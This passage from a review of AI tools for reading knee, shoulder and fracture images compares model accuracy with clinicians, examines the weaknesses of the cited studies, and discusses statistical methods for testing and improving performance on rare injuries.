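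### Ligament and meniscus tears in other studies

Studies by other teams also report better results for cruciate ligament tears than for meniscus injuries. Moraes de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists*, pooled 31 studies of anterior cruciate ligament tears and found that models had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 93%. In the four studies that also tested radiologists, the models detected 90% of tears and the radiologists 85%, with almost the same specificity. For meniscus injuries, Mohammadi, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence*, found that models did worse than clinicians on internal tests. Sensitivity was 81% for models and 85% for clinicians, and specificity was 78% and 88%.

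The ligament figures may overstate how well the models perform. Alic, Zehir and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence-assisted accurate diagnosis of anterior cruciate ligament tears* that many earlier studies left out partial tears or had no surgical confirmation. Results also varied widely between the pooled studies, so the 94% is a poor guide to what any single model will achieve.

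Of the 28 meniscus studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, 18 did not report the type of damage, so their overall results could hide poor performance on some types (hidden stratification). Accuracy can differ greatly between types, at least for human readers. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported on a study of 51 oblique radial tears, which cut diagonally into the back of the lateral meniscus and are associated with an unstable knee. Three specialist radiologists tried to distinguish them from other tears in the same area, with surgeons' findings at arthroscopy as the reference standard. The radiologists identified 83% to 91% of types 3 and 4, but only 13% to 25% of type 1 and 0% to 27% of type 2. The figures for types 1 and 2 are very rough, because the percentages suggest groups of only about eight and 11 tears. Still, a developer who took labels from routine reports would have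 few correctly labelled examples of these two types, and a test set labelled the same way wouldn't reveal the problem.

Labels are also less reliable when injuries occur together. In *Evaluation of meniscal injury on magnetic resonance imaging and knee arthroscopy*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied 185 patients with a torn anterior cruciate ligament. MRI findings on meniscus injury were correct in only 69.2% of them.

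### Partial tears in the shoulder

Most research on tendons concerns the rotator cuff, the four tendons around the shoulder joint. The supraspinatus, which runs over the top of the joint, is the one most often damaged. A full-thickness tear goes right through the tendon and often needs surgery. A partial-thickness tear goes only part of the way through, and on MRI it can look like tendinopathy, in which the tendon is thickened and worn but not torn. Partial tears are therefore subtle, but they are not rare. *AI-Assisted Detection of Supraspinatus Tendon Pathologies Using a Hierarchical Deep Learning Model* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of people over 60 have at least a partial tear of this tendon.

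#### A stepwise model

Chen and colleagues divided 1,192 shoulder scans from Taiwan into intact tendons (449), tendinopathy or partial tears (235) and full tears (508). They compared two ways of classifying the scans. In the first, a single network sorted them into all three groups. In the second, one network identified full tears, and another then separated the remaining scans into intact tendons and tendinopathy or partial tears. Both methods used the same type of network and the same scans, and both began by flipping images of left shoulders to look like right ones.

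The steps can help because a three-way network can report a full tear even when the two milder options together score higher. Suppose the scores for a scan are 40% for a full tear, 35% for the middle group and 25% for an intact tendon. The three-way network picks the highest score and reports a full tear. The stepwise model first compares a full tear (40%) with everything else (60%) and rules out a full tear. It then compares 35% with 25% and reports the middle group.

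The results for patients in the middle group fit this explanation:

| Result for tendinopathy or partial tears | Internal, stepwise | Internal, three-way | External, stepwise | External, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 (68.1%) | 27 (57.4%) | 5 (45.5%) | 2 (18.2%) |
| Reported as a full tear | 8 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Reported as intact | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 47 | 47 | 11 | 11 |

In the internal test, the whole gain came from tendons that the three-way network had reported as fully torn. The number reported as intact did not change, so the steps helped the model grade the severity of damage but did not help it detect more damage.

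The external result rests on only 11 patients, so although it looks more impressive, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 21% to 72% for the stepwise model and from 5% to 48% for the three-way model. A difference of three patients could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as a trend.

The stepwise model also produced more false positives in the external test. It put six of the 35 intact tendons into the middle group, compared with two for the three-way network. It also recognised 40 of the 43 full tears, while the three-way network recognised 42. Its overall accuracy was therefore lower (76.4% against 79.8%). The second network also can't correct the first network's mistakes, and the first misclassified 11 of the 89 external scans.

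The reference standard differed between the groups. Surgeons confirmed the full tears by arthroscopy, but a radiologist and two orthopaedic surgeons assigned the other labels from MRI. The middle group's sensitivity therefore measures agreement with expert readers. It also doesn't show how many partial tears the model detected, because the group includes tendons with no tear.

Chen and colleagues excluded patients with tumours, earlier shoulder surgery, a previous fracture around the shoulder, or bone death in the head of the upper arm bone. They also excluded anyone whose X-ray showed arthritis of grade 2 or higher (at least a definite bone spur). Many older people have both arthritis and worn tendons, so the results provide little information about a large group of likely patients.

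#### A comparison with orthopaedic doctors

In October, Büyükdoğan, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2026) published *YOLO11m-Based Artificial Intelligence Versus Orthopaedic Physician Panels for Arthroscopy-Referenced Three-Category MRI Classification*, which used arthroscopy to establish the correct classification for every patient. Of the 258 patients, all from one hospital in Istanbul, 60 had intact tendons, 86 had partial tears and 112 had full tears. The study covered three of the four rotator cuff tendons together. Twelve orthopaedic doctors were divided by experience into four panels of three, and each panel answered by majority vote.

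| Reader | Correct among the three categories |
|---|---|
| Senior specialists | 91.1% |
| Model | 84.1% |
| Junior specialists | 82.2% |
| Senior residents | 72.9% |
| Junior residents | 67.1% |

The model was significantly more accurate than both resident panels. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the senior specialists after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.060), but the specialists were significantly better at deciding whether a tear was full-thickness.

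The model was again least accurate on partial tears. It classified 61 of the 86 correctly (70.9%), compared with about 90% of full tears and 92% of intact tendons. It reported 17 of the other 25 partial tears as full and eight as intact. A patient whose partial tear is reported as full might be referred to a surgeon unnecessarily, and one whose tear is missed might get no treatment for it.

The conditions put the doctors at a disadvantage. They saw a single MRI sequence as a ten-second video, played twice, and could not pause it, zoom in or look at the tendon from another direction. They also knew nothing about the patient's symptoms. The model used the same sequence, the only kind it had trained on. The surgeons had seen the MRI before operating, which may have influenced how they described the tendon.

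Gaps in the records make the study harder to trust. Büyükdoğan and colleagues no longer had the complete software or the individual ratings available for checking, and they withdrew their figures on how consistently doctors read the same scan twice. In the remaining figures, the three junior residents gave the same answer for 252 of the 258 patients, although their panel was wrong about a third of the time. Such close agreement is unusual among people who make that many errors independently.

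Aşık, Yazıcı and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multimodal Fusion of Multi-Sequence MRI and Clinical Metadata*, reported a far higher score, an AUC of 0.996 for detecting rotator cuff tears in 199 patients, but their marking was easier. Their labels came from specialists' readings of the same scans given to the model, and they state that the score measures agreement with those specialists, not accuracy against surgery. The model also only had to detect a tear, not classify it as partial or full. The 0.996 came from the best of many combinations of scans and patient details that they tried, and they did no external test.

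### Commercial tools, ultrasound and joints after surgery

Vuskov and colleagues identified Keros, made by the French company Incepto Medical, as the only tool with European certification for helping doctors read knee MRI. Its reports cover cartilage, menisci, two ligaments and several other findings. Incepto Medical says doctors should not rely on it alone for a diagnosis. No independent study seems to have measured a commercial tool's accuracy on cartilage against arthroscopy.

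The closest published test concerns bone marrow oedema, a build-up of fluid inside the bone that can follow an injury or accompany arthritis. *Enhancing knee MRI bone marrow lesion detection with artificial intelligence* (Maarek, Cordelle and colleagues, 2025) found that Keros alone had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 95%. Incepto's employees did some of the analysis and writing, and the study excluded scans distorted by metal. The paper describes the test as external, but the training and test scans both came from three private imaging groups with 15 centres in France and Switzerland. If these were the same centres, the study didn't test the tool on scans from new centres.

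The Keros software gives a patch of oedema a lower confidence score the further it lies from cartilage. This reduces false alarms from normal marrow in the middle of the bone, and it suits arthritis, where oedema usually lies just beneath the cartilage. But in atypical cases, a tumour or stress fracture further from the joint can cause oedema, and the software would give that oedema a lower score too. The study did not report results for such patients.

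Researchers have also tested a knee MRI tool for cartilage, menisci and ligaments in ordinary practice. Dargan reports in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America that ten private Swiss centres took part. According to Carey, in *Good news, bad news about AI for knee MRI reports*, the study compared how long radiologists took to report 1,285 consecutive scans. Reporting time doesn't show whether the tool detects uncommon injuries.

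Ultrasound is cheaper and more widely available than MRI, but its results depend heavily on the operator. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal deep learning integrating ultrasonographic and clinical data*, cite a median sensitivity of only 65% for partial rotator cuff tears when people read the images. They trained a model on ultrasound images and clinical details from 947 patients at a hospital in Wuxi, China. The clinical details included whether the patient could lower the arm slowly. In the 30% of patients set aside for testing, the model detected 94.6% of supraspinatus tears with a specificity of 78.6%.

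Two-thirds of the tears in the whole group were partial. If the test patients had the same mix, the model must have detected at least 92% of partial tears, even if every tear it missed was partial. That is much higher than the 65% for human readers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The reference standard was MRI, which misses some partial tears, and the model received the results of the physical examination as well as the images. Three experienced specialists also made all the recordings on one type of machine, which removed much of the variation that makes ultrasound difficult.

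There is very little evidence on joints that have already had surgery. Chen et al., Büyükdoğan et al. and Jiang et al. all excluded patients with an earlier operation on the same shoulder. In Wuxi, this removed 112 of 1,192 otherwise eligible patients. None of these studies can show whether a model would detect a new tear in a repaired tendon.

Vuskov and colleagues included knees after surgery, and their model recognised reconstructed ligaments almost perfectly. However, the model detects only whether a surgeon has replaced the ligament, not whether the replacement is intact. In one of their example images, metal in the thigh bone had distorted the scan, and the model wrongly classified an intact posterior cruciate ligament as damaged.

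## General-purpose AI models as image readers

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also accept X-rays and scans, although they were not designed specifically to find fractures. Some doctors already use them this way, and patients upload their own scans too. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found that they often discussed difficult cases with a chatbot.

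### From image squares to words

A typical model first cuts the image into small squares. A picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, for example, gives 1,024 squares of 32 × 32 pixels. A network called an image encoder converts each square into a token, a list of numbers in the same format the model uses for pieces of words. The model processes the image tokens together with the tokens from the user's question, then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks a likely one.

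Many services also shrink large images before the model reads them. If a service reduces an X-ray from 3,000 pixels across to 1,000, a crack two pixels wide becomes narrower than one pixel.

A general-purpose model can name any disease it has learned about, whereas a single-task tool can report only a fixed list of findings. The general-purpose model can also use the patient's history, such as a recent fall or years of treatment with an osteoporosis drug, because it accepts text as well as images.

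A general-purpose model has no tuned threshold like those in BoneView. When a doctor asks a chatbot whether a bone is broken, it answers "yes" or "no", and a hospital that wants fewer missed fractures has no setting to adjust. The doctor can also ask for a percentage, but the model generates it the same way as the rest of its text, and it is often too high.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tried to build a better confidence score. They ran four models 20 times on each of 94 multiple-choice quiz cases. For each answer, they multiplied the share of runs that chose it by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of the 20 runs choose answer A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 48%. The score's AUC for separating correct answers from wrong ones was 0.83 for Google's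 Gemini 3 Pro and 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The method could help a hospital decide which answers to distrust, but it requires running the model many times on each case.

### GPT-5 and wrist fractures

In October 2026 the journal *Emergency Radiology* published a test of GPT-5 on fractures at the wrist end of the radius. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026) ("ChatGPT fails an X-ray reading exam"), the researchers used 396 frontal images from MURA, Stanford's public X-ray collection. Two orthopaedic surgeons agreed on the correct answers, so the test did not rely on MURA's original labels. GPT-5 received each image in a separate conversation, with one yes-or-no question about a fracture and no patient history. It gave no clear answer for 26 images, which the researchers left out of the main analysis.

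| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answered yes | 87 | 59 | 146 |
| GPT-5 answered no | 83 | 141 | 224 |
| Total | 170 | 200 | 370 |

Sensitivity was 51.2% and specificity was 70.5%. Leaving out the 26 unclear answers doesn't change the results much. Even if all 26 images showed a fracture, sensitivity would range from 44% if every unclear answer counted as a miss to 58% if every one counted as a detection.

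GPT-5's answers gave little information about whether a wrist was broken. The chance that an image showed a fracture was 46% before GPT-5 answered, 60% after a "yes" and 37% after a "no".

*Diagnostic power of ChatGPT 4 in distal radius fracture detection* (Mert, Stoerzer and colleagues, 2024) compared an earlier ChatGPT model with BoneView on the same wrist X-rays. BoneView did significantly better, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 98%. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models of the GPT-4o generation also did worse on children's wrists than a network trained for the task.

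The GPT-5 test was harder than ordinary practice in some ways, because a doctor would normally have a side view and know where the patient felt pain. *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma* (Erginoğlu, Ülgen and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose model using both X-rays and clinical data from 1,136 consecutive emergency patients in Ankara. Sensitivity was higher than in the GPT-5 test, at 76.9%, but specificity was only 66.8%. The patients and body parts also differed, so the study can't show how much the clinical data helped.

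The 51.2% figure is for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. OpenAI has since released several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. These may do considerably better, because scores on difficult radiology cases have risen quickly since GPT-5, but no one seems to have published a fracture test of the models current in late 2026.

### Scores on rare and expert-level cases

Datta and colleagues built the first version of Radiology's Last Exam from 50 difficult cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Nine of the cases involved bones, joints or muscles. Each reader saw one image without any history and had to give the single most specific diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. The researchers kept the images private so that companies could not train models on them.

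Two months later, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the team reported results for a newer model on the same 50 cases:

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Four qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% in the web version, 57% on average in three runs through the programming interface |
| Four radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
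| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |

The trainees' overall score of 45% is doubtful. The original paper also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages 56% across the 50 cases. If 56% is right, Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the trainees, not better.

The second version of the test has 200 cases and also measures how well a model recognises its own uncertainty. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains the scoring. Readers rate their confidence in each diagnosis. A confident correct answer earns ten points, a confident wrong one loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000 points.

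A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 120 right would score (120 − 80) × 10 = 400. If another model answered only 120 cases with full confidence, got 100 right and replied "I don't know" to the other 80, it would score (100 − 20) × 10 = 800, despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Claude, although its raw accuracy was the highest of the models and close to that of the radiologists. Several top models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. For a patient with a rare disease, a confident wrong diagnosis can be worse than no diagnosis, because it may stop a doctor from looking further.

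Other tests supply the patient's history as well as images. *MedReaMM* (2026) contains 625 cases, mostly rare, atypical or affecting several parts of the body, with an average of 2.79 images each. Most of the 23 models tested scored below 50%. The cases come from medical journals and case databases, so they may have been in some models' training data. *MMRareBench* (2026) has 1,756 questions on rare diseases, with 7,958 images from published case reports, and includes controls intended to limit this overlap.

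### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

Datta and colleagues checked GPT-5's written reasoning for findings the model missed and for wrong conclusions it drew from findings it detected. Either error can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

GPT-5 made an error of seeing in a patient in whom the lower end of the tube from a kidney had ballooned into the bladder. It missed this and described cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys were normal. In a patient with a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the shoulder blade, the error was one of reasoning. GPT-5 correctly noted that the collarbone was too high, but it diagnosed a backward dislocation of the shoulder, which is a different joint.

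Some of the reasoning errors were biased towards common diseases. One patient's upper thigh bone had not developed fully. GPT-5's reasoning briefly identified the right features but then returned to its first answer, developmental dysplasia of the hip, which is far more common. GPT-5 also tended to label rare chest diseases as pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Datta and colleagues suggest that common diseases dominate the public images used in training.

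The researchers concluded that the models often made errors of seeing, especially missed findings, but they did not publish counts. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reveal how it reached its answer. When they raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds, but its score rose only from 25% to 26%. This is some further evidence of errors of seeing, because longer reasoning can't help much if the model has not detected the finding.

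Everyday images show a similar pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text. However, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and none of the questions were medical.

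Results on other visual tests differ widely. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models scored 65.6% when given three tries at each question. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about the relative positions of objects in real scenes and people answered 87.2%, though the people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On simulated scenes, people did better than every model without special training for the test. Good results on one kind of visual task are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can detect a faint fracture line.

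The closest medical test that separates seeing from diagnosing uses microscope images of diseased tissue. In *CaseScope* (2026), four proprietary models checked whether a named finding was present and were right 83% to 93% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Yet the best of them correctly diagnosed only 61.7% of the teaching cases when it had to be right in each of ten orderings of the answer options. The wrong answers tended to be the disease that classically looks similar. This suggests that reasoning is also a substantial source of error in the strongest models. However, confirming a finding named in the question is easier than noticing one without help, so the test probably understates errors of seeing.

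### Broad knowledge and rare diagnoses

The best argument for general-purpose models is that they have learned about many diseases from text. For example, a general model can name Paget's disease, which the fracture tool Smarturgences could not report. It may also recognise the disease in an image by using written descriptions it has learned, even if its training included few images of the disease.

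Models can do well with written information. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model received medical profiles and patient histories from emergency cases. Its diagnosis was correct or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Most emergency patients have common conditions, though. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, 2026) tested language models on the records of 145 real patients with rare diseases, and the models did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. The task used text, so poor image reading can't explain this result.

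Broad knowledge is most likely to help when a disease is rare but plainly visible, or when a radiologist has already described the findings. It can do little when the model misses a subtle fracture. The model may then use the patient's history as a shortcut and misjudge unusual patients. In *CaseScope*, most of the open models gained little from extra images of the teaching cases, while one line stating where the tissue came from made more difference.

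### Models that draft radiology reports

Some developers train models of this kind specifically on medical images to draft reports for radiologists to check. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes one that Northwestern University in Chicago used for all plain X-rays from November 2023 to April 2024. Radiologists completed reports 15.5% faster with the drafts, and a review of 800 examinations found no difference in accuracy.

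The team also measured how well the model flagged a rare and dangerous finding, an unexpected collapsed lung that needed treatment. Across 97,651 examinations, sensitivity was 72.7% and specificity was 99.9%. Morton reports that the model flagged 78 examinations with this finding. If all 78 were real cases, no whole-number total would give a sensitivity of 72.7%, so the 78 probably include false alarms. The number of real cases could be very small. Detecting 8 of 11, for example, would give 72.7%, with an interval from 39% to 94%.

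Even if nearly all 78 were real, only about one examination in 1,000 would have had this finding. A random sample of 800 would then contain fewer than one case on average, so the accuracy review could not have shown whether the drafts made radiologists more or less likely to miss it.

Specialised training doesn't always produce a better reader. In *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026), the company reports that its model, trained on six million examinations, scored 86.5 on the short-case part of the British qualifying examination, where the pass mark was 73.2. None of the other models the company tested passed. On the older rapid-reading part, Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 24.3% of the papers. But in the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models trained for medicine did much worse than the leading general-purpose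 models. These weaker models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

Examinations also test something different from routine detection. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) notes that general-purpose models can match radiology trainees on examination questions, but that the models' ability to detect abnormalities in clinical practice remains unclear. Harrison.ai's announcement gives no sensitivity for any rare fracture, cartilage defect or tendon tear.

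## Testing for rare-case errors and reducing them

A hospital needs enough patients with a rare injury to measure how often a fracture tool misses it. The Danish study by Bruun and colleagues found 0% sensitivity for fractures of the medial cuneiform, a small bone in the midfoot, but that figure seems to be based on only four fractures, and its 95% confidence interval extended to 60%.

### What small numbers can show

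The upper end of that interval is about 60%. If a tool's true sensitivity is s, the chance that it misses all four fractures is (1 − s)⁴. At a sensitivity of 60%, that is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, which is close to the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end.

A simpler formula, which Gurabi and colleagues used for their intervals, fails for groups this small:

interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

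Here p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of patients with a fracture. The formula works well for their two samples, each with more than 400 such patients. But when a tool misses the fracture in all four patients who have one, p is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though four patients are too few to establish the sensitivity exactly.

Perfect scores need similar caution. If a tool's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n fractures is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

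(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 fractures without a miss, the tool could still miss up to one in ten. In Leipzig, Smarturgences detected all 24 fractures of one type at the top of the shinbone, so its true miss rate for them could be as high as about 12%.

To establish a sensitivity of at least 90%, a hospital therefore needs at least 29 rare fractures and no misses. A good tool would often fail such a strict test. Larger tests can allow some misses:

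| Rare fractures tested | Misses allowed | Chance that a tool with a true sensitivity of 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% |
| 179 | 11 | 81% |

At the Danish rate of about four medial cuneiform fractures per 2,783 patients, a hospital would need about 20,000 injured patients to collect 29 of them and about 125,000 to collect 179. For injuries this rare, hospitals would have to pool their cases or search many years of archives.

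### Which patients a test includes

Many studies exclude rare and atypical cases, which makes them even scarcer. Gurabi and colleagues, at Semmelweis University in Budapest, left out 40 X-rays of old, healed fractures and 88 taken to follow up a known fracture. They also left out poor images and any with casts or metalwork. The number of patients fell only from 2,004 to 1,914, but the patients removed probably included many of those whose X-rays are hardest for a model to read.

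Some of these exclusions are reasonable. A follow-up X-ray is not taken to look for a new fracture, and experts may not agree on a blurred image. But emergency departments see such patients, and leaving them out can improve a tool's score. In the Danish sample, excluding the patients with old fractures would have raised overall specificity from 88% to about 91%.

Exclusions can also remove the cases that matter most for a decision. When Evans and colleagues retrained a version of BoneView on suspected child abuse cases, they left out children with brittle bone disease and other genetic conditions that change the skeleton. They also left out examinations that remained inconclusive after an expert's review. This gave them cleaner labels, but doctors who suspect abuse have to consider whether brittle bone disease could explain the fractures.

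A consecutive sample, which takes every eligible patient in order of arrival, shows how a tool performs on a hospital's usual mix of cases. According to AuntMinnie, the team that tested RBfracture at three European hospitals chose this design and contrasted it with curated collections. However, a consecutive sample may include few rare injuries, which makes the results for them imprecise. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* studied 642 consecutive hip and pelvis patients, and its confidence interval for fractures of the hip socket ran from 28% to 85%.

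An enriched sample contains extra cases of the injury being studied. Salzmann and colleagues collected 197 femoral neck fractures that had barely moved, and their interval for BoneView's sensitivity ran only from 96.3% to 99.7%. But half of the hips in their sample had a fracture, so it can't show what share of the tool's alarms would be right in an emergency department. The way researchers choose the extra cases can also make them easier or harder than usual. A hospital could test the tool on consecutive patients, then on every case of the rare injury from several years of records, and report the two sets of results separately.

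### Finding weak subgroups

The methods that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used to find weak subgroups each have drawbacks. Labelling subtypes in advance takes expert time and covers only the groups that someone thought of. The hip and pelvis study used the AO/OTA system, an international set of codes for a fracture's location and pattern, for this labelling, which made it possible to identify the types that the tool missed most often.

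Checking many small groups also produces false leads. If a tool is equally good in 20 groups and researchers test each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different from the rest. Researchers therefore need to confirm any unexpected weakness in new patients from the same group.

Another approach is to review the tool's errors and look for what they have in common. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, the software missed 60 of 936 fractures, including 21 small avulsions and ten buckle fractures. *An Interpretable Hybrid SFNet Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Site Bone Fracture Detection* describes a review of 145 missed fractures. Most were hairline cracks, fractures whose pieces had not moved apart, or fractures that lay behind other bones. Heatmaps of the regions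 that most influenced the output often highlighted a nearby high-contrast bone edge instead of the fracture.

Error reviews take little work and can reveal unexpected problems, such as the Adelaide hip model's errors on abnormal bones. But they don't give a miss rate. The 21 missed avulsions could be most of the avulsions in the sample or a small share of them, and a type with only four cases can add no more than four errors. Once a review suggests that a tool is weak on a group of cases, someone still has to count the cases in that group that the tool got right to calculate the miss rate.

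Clustering groups images automatically, without subtype labels. But a person must look through each group on which the model performs poorly and work out what its images have in common, which is sometimes unclear.

#### When patient details are missing

Li and colleagues developed a method called CAPRA for hospitals whose images lack details such as the patient's age or the type of camera. CAPRA uses a small set of images that do have these details to train helper models to estimate them from the image alone, then uses the same set to correct the helper models' probabilities. It then groups the remaining images by estimated details and compares the main model's errors across the groups. The groups have readable names, such as an age band or "fair image quality", so a doctor can judge whether a difference makes sense.

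On photographs of the eye, CAPRA's groups matched the true details for 83% of images, against 38% for ordinary clustering. On chest X-rays, CAPRA did slightly worse (70.5% against 72.2%). Most of the benefit on the eye photographs was reached when 2% to 5% of the images had recorded details.

CAPRA was tested only on images of eyes, skin and chests. The approach might suit fractures, because casts, metalwork and growth plates are visible on an X-ray. It would help less with the rarest injuries, because it excludes very small groups. Its main comparison of weak groups also left out any with fewer than 20 images.

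### Training for the worst group

Once developers know which groups are weak, they can use group-robust training, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) gives the basic formula, which in simplified notation is

minimise over θ: the largest, over all groups g, of (1 ÷ n_g) × (the sum of the losses in group g)

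where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and n_g for the number of training images in group g. Dividing by n_g means that a group of 20 images counts as much as one of 20,000.

In the earlier example, common fractures had an average loss of 0.20 and a rare type, 2% of the total, had a loss of 1.50. If a change to the network raised the loss on common fractures to 0.30 and halved the loss on the rare type to 0.75, the overall average would rise from 0.226 to 0.309, so ordinary training would avoid the change. Group-robust training would favour it, because the worst group's loss would fall from 1.50 to 0.75.

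The method also protects against changes in the mix of patients. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that the groups' shares in the training data depend on how doctors ordered tests at the time, and those practices may change. The average loss can't be higher than the worst group's, whatever the new mix.

Improving a model's performance on rare cases often worsens its performance on common ones. Among 1,000 fractures, 20 of them rare, raising sensitivity for the rare type from 25% to 75% would detect ten more. If sensitivity for the other 980 fell from 92% to 90%, the model would miss about 20 more of those. The change is worthwhile only if a missed rare fracture does much more harm than a missed common one, or if doctors are likely to notice the common ones themselves.

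Published measurements of group-robust training for fractures, cartilage or tendons are hard to find. Li and colleagues tested several methods for detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The groups were defined by age, sex and type of X-ray view, but the methods were not given these details during training.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group | Balanced accuracy with CAPRA | Accuracy in the worst group with CAPRA |
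|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the loss of the worst estimated group | 65.6% | 48.1% | 82.5% | 61.4% |
| Give extra weight to images that an early version got wrong | 81.0% | 61.5% | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Retrain only the last layer, on balanced data | 89.5% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 74.5% |

In the middle row, adding CAPRA's groups raised accuracy in the worst group by 5.4 points but lowered balanced accuracy by 2.4 points. In the bottom row, it lowered both. Group-robust training did worst of the three, although Li and colleagues note that it is poorly suited to a test in which the true groups are unknown. The simplest method did best here, so a developer would need to compare several methods on the relevant images.

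### More examples and local retraining

The obvious remedy for a model that has seen too few cases of an injury is to collect more, but this takes a lot of work. Evans and colleagues gathered more than a decade of examinations from Sheffield, including 1,227 with fractures. A medical student drew a box around each fracture and recorded its type, age and position, and a consultant checked every one. They had finished labelling only 329 examinations when they retrained the model, and the gain in sensitivity was within the margin of error.

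Finishing the other 898 would give the model almost four times as many examples and make the test more precise. If the team again kept a fifth for testing, it would have about 245 examinations with fractures instead of about 66, which would roughly halve the margin of error.

Developers can also train a network on a related task that has more labels. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal damage* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict from a knee X-ray whether MRI would show damage to the cartilage or menisci. The study had MRI labels for only 2,561 knees with little or no visible arthritis, but arthritis grades for 8,260. When the network also learned to grade arthritis, its AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for cartilage damage and from 0.62 to 0.72 for meniscus damage. These are internal results,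 and the damage was common (31% and 26% of knees), but the same approach could help with a rare finding that shares visible features with a common one.

An easier option is to make altered copies of existing images by rotating or flipping them. A network trained on them learns that a fracture can appear at another angle, but a hundred copies of 12 torn ligaments still show the same 12 tears. In *FRAC-MAS*, Iyer, Bhathawala and colleagues (2026) used altered copies to even out the number of X-rays in eight categories, seven of them fracture types. Their combined model still correctly classified only 12 of 17 transverse fractures (straight across the bone) and 12 of 17 oblique fractures (diagonal). The two types look alike, so equal numbers of training images did not remove the difficulty.

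Software can also generate entirely new images, which might help with an injury whose appearance experts can describe precisely. But a generator trained on a handful of real cases may only repeat them with small variations. It could also add a flaw to its images that the network learns to recognize instead of the injury. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether synthetic X-rays improve the detection of rare fractures. Testing this would require real cases that the generator was not trained on.

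Retraining on a hospital's own images addresses a different problem, unfamiliar equipment and patients. For example, it improved MRNet's results on the Croatian knee scans. Sometimes changing the model's threshold is enough, as it was for the Adelaide hip model at Stanford, though this also caused more false alarms. But one hospital has even fewer rare cases than a large developer, so local retraining can adapt a model to a new scanner more easily than it can train the model to recognize a new injury. The hospital also has to retest the changed model.

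### Leaving uncertain images to a clinician

A model that can't be made accurate on every image can sometimes abstain, giving no answer and leaving the image to a clinician. BoneView's "doubt" output can serve this purpose. But in the study by Salzmann and colleagues, BoneView labeled the two fractures it missed outright as "negative", so sending only doubtful hips to a clinician would not have caught them.

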